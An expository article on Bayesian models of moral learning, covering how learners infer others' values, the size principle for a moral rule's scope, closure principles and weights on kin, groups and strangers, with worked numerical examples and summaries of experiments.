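# Bayesian models of how ethical values are learned, extended to new cases and fitted to individuals

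## Moral learning as inference from evidence

Bayesian models of moral learning describe mathematically how a learner works out what people value from their choices, judgments, corrections and rewards. A value here is whatever a person or group treats as good, bad, required or forbidden, and a model represents it as a number, a weight or a rule. Cognitive scientists use the models to explain how children acquire a moral outlook, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to design systems that can learn people's values without a complete list of instructions. The learner uses a method from statistics, assigning a probability to each of several candidate accounts of someone's values and updating the probabilities as evidence arrives.

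Children and machines both have to learn moral values from limited evidence. A child sees her father give up his seat on a bus, hears her aunt complain about a cousin who never visits, and gets scolded for taking a toy. From such examples she has to form expectations about people she has never met, in situations nobody has described to her. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, point out that adults seldom state the principles behind their decisions or how much weight each one carries. The child must infer these from particular decisions, which reflect the principles only indirectly and with a good deal of noise. Linguists call a similar gap in language learning the "poverty of the stimulus".

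The evidence is ambiguous as well as thin. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studies the binary dictator game, a very simple social choice in which one player picks between two fixed divisions of points and the other player has no say. Suppose one option gives the chooser four points more than the alternative and gives the other player two points more. Someone who cares about the total will take it, as will someone who cares only about their own points and someone who wants to beat the other player. The choice underdetermines the chooser's values, because all three motives explain it equally well. Only the person who cares about the total would take an option that costs the chooser two points and gives the other player four, so that offer would distinguish them from the selfish and the competitive chooser.

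### Bayes' rule and a small example

A Bayesian treatment starts by fixing the hypothesis space, the set of possible values that the learner considers at all. Each hypothesis $h$ has a prior probability $P(h)$, the learner's degree of belief in it before the evidence. Each also has a likelihood $P(d \mid h)$, which is how probable the observed data $d$ would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior probability, the degree of belief after the evidence:

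$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule sums over every hypothesis in the space, which makes the posteriors add up to one. A hypothesis becomes more probable when it predicts the evidence better than its competitors do. This is also why, under some conditions, examples favour narrow rules over broad ones, an effect called the "size principle". If every hypothesis makes the evidence equally probable, the evidence doesn't change the probability of any of them.

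To forecast a new case $x$, the learner averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is the predictive probability:

$$P(x \mid d) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h \mid d)$$

Suppose a child considers two hypotheses about her new neighbour. If he is generous, he helps a stranger on 70% of the occasions when he could. If he is reserved, he does so on 20%. She starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, then sees him help twice. If the occasions are independent given his character, the likelihood of two acts of help is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if he is generous and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if he is reserved. The equal priors cancel, so the probability that he is generous is now 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04), or about 0.92. The probability that he helps on the next occasion is then 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 0.66.

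| Acts of help seen | Probability that he is generous | Forecast for the next occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

If he refuses on the third occasion instead, the probability that he is generous drops from 0.92 to 0.82, and the forecast drops to 0.61. The drop in the probability that he is generous is small because generous people, on this definition, refuse 30% of the time.

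The forecast of 0.66 is a little lower than the 0.70 the child would give if she simply settled on the likelier hypothesis, because it includes her remaining doubt. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) calls the first approach model averaging and the second model selection. The prior also matters a great deal when there is little evidence. A more suspicious child, who began with only a 0.1 probability that the neighbour is generous, would raise that probability to about 0.58 after the same two acts.

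However many acts of help the child sees, her forecast can never rise above 0.70, because her hypothesis space doesn't include a man who always helps. If the neighbour does always help, more evidence will make her more confident, but her forecast will still be wrong. This kind of error is called a misspecification, because it lies in the model itself and not in the arithmetic.

Working models have larger hypothesis spaces. In one version of Stanley and colleagues' model, a chooser's weight on their own payoff and weight on the other player's payoff can each take 21 values, which gives 441 combinations. After each observed choice, the model multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every combination, and the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next.

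### How values turn into choices

In the example the figures of 0.7 and 0.2 were simply given. A full model derives such figures from the values themselves, and for that it needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. Strict maximisation will not do. If people always took the option they valued most, a single act out of character would send the true hypothesis to probability zero, and no later evidence could revive it. Modellers therefore use a noisy choice rule, on which people choose better options more often but not always. The usual form is the softmax function, which with only two options reduces to the logistic function:

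$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the utility of option $a$ to the chooser, calculated from the values under consideration, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the chooser follows it. When $\beta$ is zero, the choice is random. As $\beta$ grows, the chooser comes to pick the option with the highest utility almost every time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the rule in this form, while Stanley and colleagues write it with a "temperature" equal to $1/\beta$, so a higher temperature makes choices more random.

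Suppose helping lowers the chooser's welfare by 1 unit and raises a stranger's by 3, and doing nothing has a utility of zero. A person's moral weight on the stranger measures how much the stranger's welfare counts in that person's choices. With a moral weight of 0.5, helping has a utility of −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. With a moral weight of 0.1, the utility is −0.7. If $\beta$ is 1, people with these two weights help with probabilities 0.62 and 0.33, so seeing one act of help nearly doubles a learner's odds in favour of the larger weight. If $\beta$ is 5, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.03, and the same act multiplies the odds by more than thirty. How much a learner should conclude from one good deed therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which represents how consistent she takes people to be.

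Simulations suggest that altruism is easier to infer from consistent choices. Stanley and colleagues paired artificial choosers with artificial observers for 24 rounds and compared the altruism the observers inferred with the altruism programmed into the choosers. Over the last three rounds, the correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent third of choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic third.

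The rule creates a further ambiguity, because choices alone cannot distinguish strong values followed erratically from weak values followed consistently. In a model where utility is a weighted sum, doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves each choice probability unchanged. Modellers therefore have to fix the scale. Stanley and colleagues, for example, add a small penalty on large weights so that the fitting procedure settles on one answer. A single $\beta$ also treats slips of attention, real indecision and any consideration the modeller left out as the same "noise".

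### Learning about a person and a group at once

So far the learner has observed only one person. Ordinary moral learning involves many people, most of whom supply very little evidence. A hierarchical model deals with this by learning individuals' values and the distribution of values in their group at the same time. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' version, each person weights a few principles, such as favouring kin or caring about everyone, and these weights vary around a group average. The learner starts without knowing the average or anyone's individual weights, and every choice she observes gives her evidence about both. The group estimate then gives her a starting point for the next member she meets. When she has seen only one or two choices by someone, the model pulls its estimate for that person towards the group average, an adjustment statisticians call partial pooling.

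The learner can therefore become sure of general patterns before she is sure of particular cases. If she sees twenty villagers make two choices each, her estimate for any one villager rests on two observations of that villager, while her estimate of what villagers are like in general draws on forty. Cognitive scientists call this the "blessing of abstraction". According to Ambuehl and colleagues, pooling across settings gives abstract regularities a larger effective sample than any single setting provides, and those regularities then narrow down the possibilities in the next setting.

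A learner who has found that a man puts great weight on kin already has a good idea of how he will treat a cousin she has never seen before. If she had instead stored a separate number for every pair of people, she would have to learn how he treats the cousin from scratch. But if she groups together people whose values have little in common, the group average will mislead her, most of all about the people she has seen least.

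### Two things called personalisation

Fitting a model to a person can mean two different things, both called "personalisation". *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) describes a robot assistant whose owner gives it feedback after each action. If the robot steals some candy and the owner objects, it should stop stealing candy and also avoid similar acts that the owner has not yet forbidden. The paper uses "personalization" for learning from feedback on a first set of actions and "generalization" for performance on actions without any feedback. Each action has a single morality score, and the learning procedure would be the same whether that score came from one owner or from the average of a thousand people.

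*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies a hierarchical Bayesian model to people's judgments about dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles. The aim is to infer an individual's moral values, as well as those the group shares, from limited data.

A system can succeed at extending values to new cases but fail at fitting them to an individual, or the reverse. If it has learned from pooled ratings, it may handle new cases well and still misjudge a user with unusual views. A system that has only memorised one user's verdicts matches that user perfectly on known cases but cannot predict their verdicts on new ones. It seems clearer to use "personalisation" only for fitting one person's values, and to describe the other task in terms of known and new cases.

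### People, ideal learners and machines

Researchers use these models to support three separate claims: that people learn this way, that an ideal learner would, and that a machine should. The claim about ideal learners is the most modest and the easiest to defend. Once someone has specified a hypothesis space, a prior and a likelihood, probability theory requires updating by Bayes' rule, and a simulation can show whether a learner who does so recovers the values behind the data. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues provide results of this kind. They simulated societies of artificial agents, tested no human participants, and describe their particular priors as provisional. Their work is good evidence that sparse and noisy observations can be enough for a learner whose hypotheses include the truth, but it is not yet evidence about children.

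Stanley and colleagues had 83 students watch four computer-controlled characters play dictator games and predict what each would do next. One character maximised the total payoff, one was selfish, one was competitive, and one reliably made itself worse off. The researchers scored each model of the students by the probability it gave to their predictions, converted to a penalty so that lower is better. Their Bayesian model scored 5,811, a version without belief updating scored 10,684, and one that used only the character's last choice scored 12,058.

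Those two rivals were weak. For 83 people making 160 predictions each, a constant forecast of 50% would score about 9,200, better than either. The Bayesian model still beats that figure comfortably. It also beats the best score, about 8,470, from more than 15,000 models that sort characters into a few discrete types. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that other designs which combine memory with new evidence might do as well. They present their model as a description of the problem people solve and do not claim that the brain performs these calculations.

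Their data also show that people can differ greatly from ideal learners. One model began with a prior that matched the true mix of the four characters, the best possible starting guess. It described the students worst of all the models compared, with a score of 17,381, presumably because the students did not know the mix at the start.

The larger literature on how people learn cause and effect has similarly mixed results. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the correct one of two causal diagrams 87% of the time when they could intervene freely on the system. In another experiment, people who had watched 50 trials did no better than chance at picking among five. People do better when they can intervene and when the system is simple and not very noisy. Moral learners mostly watch noisy examples, though they may have strong prior expectations to help them.

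Railton (2017) is more hopeful in *Moral Learning*, citing studies of infants. Twelve-month-olds look at complex moving displays for close to the time an ideal Bayesian observer model predicts. Eight-month-olds, shown a puppet that has hindered others, prefer a second puppet that hinders it to one that helps it. Results like these suggest that infants can already interpret agents and their aims, which moral learning would need, but they don't explain how a child then acquires a set of weighted principles.

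Other theories explain moral competence differently. *Universal moral grammar* models moral knowledge on knowledge of language, and defenders of this account hold that much of moral knowledge rests on innate principles. Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that moral judgments come from quick, often emotional intuitions and that reasoning usually follows to justify them. Reinforcement-learning accounts, such as an early one by Cushman (2013), trace moral judgment to the values people assign to actions, which they learn from past experience or derive from a mental model of the actions' consequences.

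The innate-grammar view is less of a rival than it looks. Any Bayesian learner needs some unlearned starting point, as Railton notes, and the dispute is over how much moral content that starting point has. Reinforcement learning presents a sharper contrast. In the simple form that Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025), in *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*, set out, the learner keeps a score $Q$ for an action and, after an outcome $r$, moves the score by a fraction $\alpha$ of the surprise:

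$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

This formula takes the outcomes of the learner's own choices as evidence and has no term for anyone else's values. A Bayesian model of the kind described above instead treats other people's choices as evidence of what they value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that moral knowledge tied to particular behaviours cannot extend flexibly to new situations.

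That objection is weaker against recent versions, in which outcomes reinforce something more general than an act. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants a series of dilemmas between following a moral rule and weighing costs and benefits. Over 13 choices, participants adjusted their approach as they saw the consequences. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, had 130 people make 125 decisions about a runaway wagon. When the wagon went where they had sent it, participants repeated their previous choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. This difference was small but statistically reliable, and the wider pattern of results suggested both habit-like learning and learning from a mental model. *A computational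 theory of learning moral weights* goes further and lets outcomes adjust the moral weights themselves, though so far only in simulations. Quite possibly, people both infer what others value from their actions and adjust their own way of deciding based on how it works out.

Whether a machine should learn values by Bayesian inference does not depend on whether people do. The method is attractive because such a machine could generalise from few examples and would estimate its own uncertainty. But recommending it also assumes that the machine ought to act on the values people hold, which successful prediction cannot establish, and that its designers can write down a hypothesis space containing those values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that start from a broad set of abstract principles and learn how to weight them. They warn that a machine with too little built-in structure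 will learn slowly and cope badly with new people and situations, while one with too much may be unable to represent the variety of people's moral views.

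## Learning how far a moral rule reaches

Adults who teach a child a moral rule seldom say exactly what it covers. A boy told not to make a mess in the kitchen may not know whether he also has to stop his sister from making one, whether the rule covers a mess he foresaw but didn't intend, or whether it applies to visitors. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that young children get little explicit instruction about moral rules, and that most of it consists of injunctions such as "no!" or "don't!". Children still form quite definite views about how far rules reach.

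In *Rational rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2021) argues that children learn how far a moral rule reaches through general-purpose statistical reasoning, much of it unconscious, about the violations that adults point out. In the earlier examples, the learner estimated how much someone cared about other people. Here, each hypothesis is a version of a rule, which the model represents as the set of events it prohibits.

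### The size principle

Suppose the boy considers two versions of the kitchen rule. The narrow version covers four kinds of event, in all of which he makes the mess himself. The wide version covers those four and four more, in which he lets a mess happen or leaves one where it is. Suppose also that each violation his parents point out is a random draw from the events that the true rule prohibits. Any one kind of event in the narrow set then has a probability of 1/4 if the narrow version is true and 1/8 if the wide version is. If his parents point out three violations, all in the narrow set, the likelihoods are:

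$$P(d \mid \text{narrow}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64} \qquad P(d \mid \text{wide}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{512}$$

The three examples favour the narrow version by 8 to 1. In general, a hypothesis that fits all $n$ examples has a likelihood of $(1/\text{size})^n$, so the advantage of the narrower hypothesis grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is called the size principle. If the boy's prior odds were 2 to 1 in favour of the wide version, his odds after the three examples are 4 to 1 in favour of the narrow one, a posterior probability of 0.8.

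| Violations pointed out, all in the narrow set | Advantage to the narrow version from the examples | Probability of the narrow version | Probability that letting a mess happen breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Letting a mess happen is a new case for the boy, because nobody has told him whether it breaks the rule. Even so, his probability that it does has dropped from 0.67 to 0.20. If the wide version were true, about half of the violations his parents mentioned should have involved letting a mess happen, and there would be only a one in eight chance that none of the three did.

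Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, illustrate the same reasoning with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with a die that has either four sides or ten. Either die could produce this sequence, but eight rolls of a ten-sided die without a number above 4 would be a suspicious coincidence. Under the size principle, the rolls favor the four-sided die by 2.5 to the power of 8, or about 1,500 to 1.

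The size principle alone isn't enough for a learner to generalise. If a learner gave the same prior probability to every logically possible set of events, the most probable set would always be the one containing only the examples, and the rule would never extend to a new case. Partington and colleagues take this point from earlier work on how children learn the meanings of words. The boy can generalise only because his hypothesis space contains a few sensible groupings, such as "messes I make", and leaves out "the three messes my parents mentioned".

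### Doing, allowing and side effects

Nichols's main application is the distinction between doing something and allowing it. Most people think that a rule against breaking promises requires them to keep their own promises, not to minimise promise-breaking in the world. May (2023) sets out the argument in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A person's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so the two readings are nested, as the size principle requires. If adults only ever object when a child breaks her own promise, the narrower reading gains support with each objection. Nichols calls such a rule act-based because it prohibits producing an outcome but not allowing it, whereas a consequence-based rule prohibits both.

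The same argument extends to intended and foreseen harm. A girl might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or she might set off the fire alarm knowing that he will cry. On this account, intended harms are a subset of the harms people knowingly cause. If every example a learner meets is an intended harm, the size principle favours a rule against intended harm alone. In philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm.

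Earlier explanations of these distinctions appealed either to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) offered the size principle as a third explanation. On this account, children use limited and ambiguous evidence to read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would, since a utilitarian considers only the overall balance of good and bad consequences. In their experiments, a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to conclude that a new rule was act-based.

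One example is surprisingly little evidence. With the kitchen numbers, it only doubles the odds and leaves the boy undecided. Perhaps the participants thought the consequence-based rule covered far more kinds of event than the act-based one. If it covered 80 kinds and the act-based rule covered 4, one example would favour the act-based rule by 20 to 1. Or they may have expected rules to be act-based before they saw the example.

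### Expectations about the next rule

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, take up the second possibility. They propose that people have encountered mostly act-based rules and have formed an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what kind of rule the next one will be. An overhypothesis works like the group average in a hierarchical model, with rules in place of people.

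As a simple illustration, suppose a learner starts by treating every possible share of consequence-based rules as equally likely. After she has met $n$ rules, $k$ of them consequence-based, her probability that the next one will be consequence-based is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one consequence-based rule and 4/5 after three. If the first three rules were act-based instead, it would fall to 1/5.

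Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to test whether people's expectations change in this way. In the first, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based ones, and then saw evidence about a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, this expectation was stronger among participants who had learned three consequence-based rules than among those who had learned one. The third used real types of law. Participants who read examples of strict liability, which holds people responsible even for accidents, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

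These results show that the expectation responds to evidence, but not that childhood experience created it, since an innate bias that experience can revise would shift in the same direction. It is also a little odd that three rules had much effect on adults. By the formula above, someone who had already met fifty rules, all act-based, should move only from about 2% to about 7%. Participants may have treated the experiment's rules as a separate family, about which they could infer little from past experience.

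### When no rule mentions the case

A learner can know the scope of every rule she has been taught and still face an action that none of them mentions. She then needs what philosophers call a closure principle, an assumption that settles all the remaining cases. The principle of natural liberty allows whatever the rules don't forbid, and the principle of residual prohibition forbids whatever they don't allow. Nichols and Gaus (2018) found in *Unspoken Rules* that people adopt one or the other depending on the rules they have learned.

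*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. For half the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and for the other half they forbade those visits. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, whether a mouse was permitted to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.9 among those who read the permissions and 5.7 among those who read the prohibitions.

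Nichols and Gaus explain this by how people expect a teacher to choose examples. A helpful teacher who knows the rules will say whatever is most informative, so her silence is evidence too. Suppose she teaches by listing prohibitions and mentions 90% of the things that are off limits. If the green barn were off limits, she would fail to mention it only 10% of the time, so her silence favours permission by 10 to 1. If she mentioned only 20% of prohibitions, the same silence would favour permission by just 1.25 to 1. Some participants explicitly treated silence as permission. In the experiments reported in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017), one participant wrote of the green barn that "until expressed it is allowed".

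Their earlier experiments also suggest that people adopt natural liberty more easily than the other principle. In the first two, with 114 and 49 participants, people who learned prohibitions reliably inferred natural liberty, while the answers of people who learned permissions did not differ from chance. In a later experiment, with 93 participants, people who learned a mixture of both kinds of rule leaned towards natural liberty. Gaus and Nichols argue that societies do better with natural liberty because it lets people explore new circumstances without first finding a permission.

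The adults in Stegall and colleagues' study knew that the rule book had only two rules, so the lack of a rule about the green barn was unusually informative. Real rule systems are rarely so complete. Gaus and Nichols mention a one-day cricket match in 1981 in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman couldn't hit a six. The written rules allowed this, but it broke an unwritten rule, and the uproar eventually drew in the Australian prime minister.

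Adults and young children generalized differently from obligations. When Stegall and colleagues told 40 other adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, the adults tended to think that visiting the green barn was not forbidden. Among children aged four to six, 23 out of 33 said it was not allowed. The children resembled adults when the rules were prohibitions, with 25 out of 35 saying that the green barn was fine. Neither age group concluded in any condition that visiting the green barn was required.

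### Whom a rule binds

Rules also vary in the people they apply to. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Norms like this, which bind or protect only some groups, are called parochial. Many are harmless, such as the rule that only cashiers may take money from the till. Some psychologists attribute parochial norms to an automatic tendency to treat whatever a group regularly does as binding on its members. Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could explain them instead.

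In one experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Depending on the condition, that group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the population. Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg.

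If the rule covered everyone, four violations in a row from a group that makes up 20% of the island would be very unlikely, while four in a row from an 80% majority would be fairly ordinary. A learner who follows the size principle should therefore be more willing to extend the rule to the other group when the violators come from the majority. An automatic group bias predicts no difference, because ribbons were equally common in both groups throughout.

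| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Extending the rule to the other group: model with equal priors | Extending the rule to the other group: adults | Extending the rule to the visitor: adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 53% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but they applied the rule much more inclusively than the model predicted. So did 120 children aged five to eight, who saw only the 20% and 80% versions. In the 20% version, the children extended the rule to the other group 52% of the time. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the size of the group much as adults did, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the proportions. Across all ages, however, the children's own statements of the rule were more often limited to one group when the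 violations came from the minority.

Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a prior that favours inclusive rules, perhaps an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. People need some such prior, since the narrower rule would otherwise be favoured whenever the examples all came from one group. But a single prior doesn't fit the adults' answers. The probability of each violation under the inclusive rule, relative to the parochial one, is four times as high for the 80% group as for the 20% group. With four violations, moving from the 20% group to the 80% group should therefore raise the odds of an inclusive reading by a factor of 4⁴, or 256, whatever the prior. The odds implied by the adults' answers rose by a factor of about 2.4.

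So large a gap has at least two possible explanations. People may have started with very different priors, so that the evidence changed only some people's minds. Or many of them may not have treated the four violations as independent random draws from everything the rule prohibits. The experiment shows that people notice the proportions, but it gives much weaker support to the particular formula.

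### Where the examples come from

The 8 to 1 advantage in the kitchen depends on how the parents' examples arise. In their 2020 paper, Partington and colleagues state their assumption that the learner treats violations as random, independent draws from the true rule. Suppose instead that the parents comment on whatever happens in the kitchen, and that 20 kinds of event are equally common there, including the eight in the wide version. Under either version of the rule, the three events the boy saw then have a probability of (1/20)³, and his parents would condemn all three. The likelihoods are equal, so the 8 to 1 advantage disappears and the boy should still think the wide version twice as likely as the narrow one.

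Under these conditions he has to wait until someone lets a mess happen in front of his parents. If they say it was fine, or watch and say nothing, he has evidence for the narrow version.

Selective attention also weakens the principle. Parents can more easily see a child knock over a glass than fail to catch one. Suppose the wide version is true, but his parents are three times as likely to point out a mess he made as one he allowed. Each kind of event in the narrow set then has a probability of 3/16 under the wide version, against 1/4 under the narrow one. Three examples now favour the narrow version by only 64 to 27, or about 2.4 to 1. With a prior of 2 to 1 for the wide version, the two are almost equally probable. A boy who ignored what his parents tend to notice would be far too confident that allowing a mess is acceptable.

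Partington and colleagues varied the size of the group but presented the violations in the same way. A more direct test of the assumption would show everyone the same four violations and vary why someone had chosen them.

Feedback on a learner's own choices avoids much of this difficulty, because she also learns when she has gone wrong. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, had 130 adults choose repeatedly which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as a picture like the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Both groups always contained the same number of people. For some participants the "correct" choice was the group with fewer, fuller spots, and for others the group with more spots. Participants made 30 choices with feedback, then 20 between new pairs without it. Those who learned to favour fewer spots followed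 the rule 94% of the time during training and 97% afterwards.

In a second experiment, with 240 adults, the groups in the final phase differed in size. When the option with fewer spots saved more people, participants trained to choose that option chose it 96% of the time, and participants who had received no feedback chose it 89% of the time. Those trained on the opposite rule chose it only 66% of the time. Most of them set the learned rule aside to save more lives, but the rule still had some influence on their choices.

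Kusev and colleagues interpret this as flexibility in people's moral preferences. It could also reflect a judgment about the rule's scope. Every training example involved groups of equal size, so a learner could reasonably have taken the rule as a tiebreaker that doesn't apply when one choice saves more people. The rule was also so arbitrary that some participants may have treated it as a puzzle with no moral content.

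### The nativist reply and the problem of wide duties

Moral nativists, such as the defenders of universal moral grammar, think that the evidence children receive is too poor for them to learn moral rules from it without innate help. The legal scholar John Mikhail stresses that people draw very fine distinctions without instruction, for instance about the duty to rescue or about which risks are unreasonable. Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, notes that nativism could also explain why people everywhere seem to have moral rules. Nichols replies that children have enough evidence, given how much a good statistical learner can extract from it.

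A nativist can reply that the size principle only ranks hypotheses the learner already has. The boy in the kitchen can favour "messes I make" over "messes I make or allow" only if he already distinguishes making from allowing. He also has to find that distinction more natural than countless others, such as the one between messes made before lunch and after it. The experiments don't show where such concepts come from.

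Children need to tell actions from accidents to understand people at all, so these concepts may be innate, or acquired early, without being specifically moral. But the experiments count against an innate and fixed preference for act-based rules or for one closure principle, because a few examples shift both preferences. Mikhail himself co-authored the barn study with Stegall, which concludes that adults and children learn closure principles rationally.

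May raises a different difficulty, which is that a theory built to explain why rules are narrow also has to explain why so many duties are wide. Many of the wrongs people do each other are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols answers that learners infer a wide rule when they receive evidence for one. The arithmetic supports this, since a narrow rule gives a probability of zero to any violation outside its scope. If the boy's parents scold him once for leaving someone else's mess on the floor, and he takes them to be applying the same rule correctly, he must reject the narrow version, however many examples had favoured it.

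But if wide duties are as common as May suggests, they weaken the claim that people expect new rules to be act-based because nearly all the rules they know are. Learners might instead form separate expectations for different families of rules, such as narrow prohibitions on theft and violence and wider duties towards friends and family. May also doubts that people learn everything about a rule's exceptions from examples of violations. They may learn that white lies are acceptable partly by noticing that nobody punishes such lies and that being told one hurts them little. Most of May's examples are failures to do something required. Stegall and colleagues' results leave a gap here, because their participants did not infer a new obligation from any of the rules they learned.

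## Learning how much to weigh kin, group and strangers

Many duties to other people have no sharp boundary that a learner could discover. A woman may accept that she should help her cousin move house, look in on an elderly neighbour and give something to strangers abroad, but not know how to divide a free Saturday and a spare hundred pounds among them. To decide, she needs some sense of how much each person's welfare counts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose a model in which she derives this from a few weighted principles, which they call a "moral theory". The model describes how a child infers other people's moral theories and then forms her own.

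### From principles to a weight on each person

The simplest agent in the model is selfish, and her utility $U^0$ is just her own welfare. A moral agent's utility $U^1$ also includes the welfare of others:

$$U^1_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,U^0_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,U^0_j$$

The number $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much agent $i$ cares about other people in general, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the moral weight she puts on person $j$. This utility is recursive because it contains other agents' utilities. Repeating the step would give an agent who also cares about the people her friends care about.

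The model calculates each moral weight from principles, so it also covers people the agent has never met:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w^p_i\, f^p(i,j)$$

Here $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if principle $p$ applies to the relationship between $i$ and $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w^p_i$ is the weight that $i$ gives to the principle. The term $\phi_{ij}$ stands for any personal attachment that the principles don't explain, such as a child's love for whoever looks after her.

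The six principles are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity. Direct reciprocity covers the particular people someone exchanges help with, and indirect reciprocity covers members of a wider cooperative community, such as employees of the same organisation. The six weights add up to one, and $\gamma$ is one minus the weight on self.

Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.40 on herself, 0.25 on kin, 0.15 on her in-group, 0.10 on all people and 0.05 on each kind of reciprocity. She can give up 2 units of welfare to provide someone else with 5. If she has no special attachments, the utility of helping is −0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 × α = 3α − 0.8. The last column of the table applies the softmax rule with $\beta$ set to 5, as in the paper's simulations.

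| Person who needs help | Principles that apply | Moral weight | Utility of helping | Probability that she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin from her in-group whom she has never met | kin, in-group, all people | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| A neighbour with whom she trades favours, in her in-group and cooperative community | in-group, all people, both kinds of reciprocity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| A stranger from her in-group | in-group, all people | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
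| A stranger from outside it | all people | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.08 |

She would probably help the unknown cousin, because three principles apply to him. By her own values, helping him is worthwhile if he gains at least about 1.3 units for each unit she gives up, while the outsider would have to gain about 6.7.

### Inferring the weights in a society of twenty

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents to test whether a learner could recover such weights from behaviour. Each agent had one relative and belonged to one of two equal groups, and each agent's weights varied around the average for its group. The learner was told who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, and had to infer the reciprocal relationships, each agent's weights and each group's average.

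The agents made two kinds of decision. In one, an agent could accept a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. In the other, an agent chose which of two people would receive a benefit, with nothing at stake for itself. The program drew new amounts for every decision. The learner's relatives and in-group made most of the decisions she saw.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report the learner's estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. She quickly inferred the weights of her relatives and in-group, but her estimate for the other group remained quite uncertain. She also identified the cooperative community quickly, because each member's behaviour is evidence about a single trait that affects many relationships. She took longer to learn direct reciprocity and made more mistakes, because each tie involves only two people.

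That difficulty matters for judging character. If a man often helps one particular outsider, he may care about everyone, or he may strongly favour his own group and have one friend outside it. The learner could distinguish the two only by seeing how he treats other outsiders, which she rarely does.

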